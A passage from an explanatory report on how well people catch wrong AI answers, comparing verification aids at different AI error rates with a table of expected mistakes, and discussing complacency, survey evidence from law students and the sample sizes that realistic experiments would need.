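A design that helps people with a weak model may make them less accurate with a strong one. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, 30% of answers were wrong. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, they would make this many mistakes per 1,000 answers, counting both right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted:

| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
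|---|---|---|
| Full article | 143 | 95 |
| Three passages | 169 | 159 |
| AI explanation | 192 | 31 |
| Accepting everything | 300 | 20 |

All three kinds of information are better than accepting every answer from the weaker AI, but none is with the stronger AI, because it gives many more right answers that people can reject by mistake. The passages rank second best with the weaker AI and worst with the stronger one, even though people who read them accept the fewest wrong answers.

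People's acceptance rates probably wouldn't stay the same, though. They would learn that the AI is usually right and reject fewer of its answers, but they would probably also miss a larger share of its errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among people looking for targets in a set of items. In one version, only 10% of the items were targets, and people missed more than half of them.

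People may also stop checking if they never see an error. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that it is sensible to copy an assistant that has always been right, and cites evidence that people check an automated aid more after seeing it fail. In a survey of 380 law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had repeatedly seen invented court cases rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more will also find more invented cases, so the survey can't show which came first.

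The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Highlighting contradictions won't help if a better model's wrong answers are consistent, and readers can't detect an error by checking the passage it came from.

Researchers therefore need to test designs on mistakes that current models naturally make, at realistic error rates. That requires much larger experiments. In Irons and colleagues' study, each group of 54 people judged about 243 wrong answers. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, each group would need about 810 people to judge as many.
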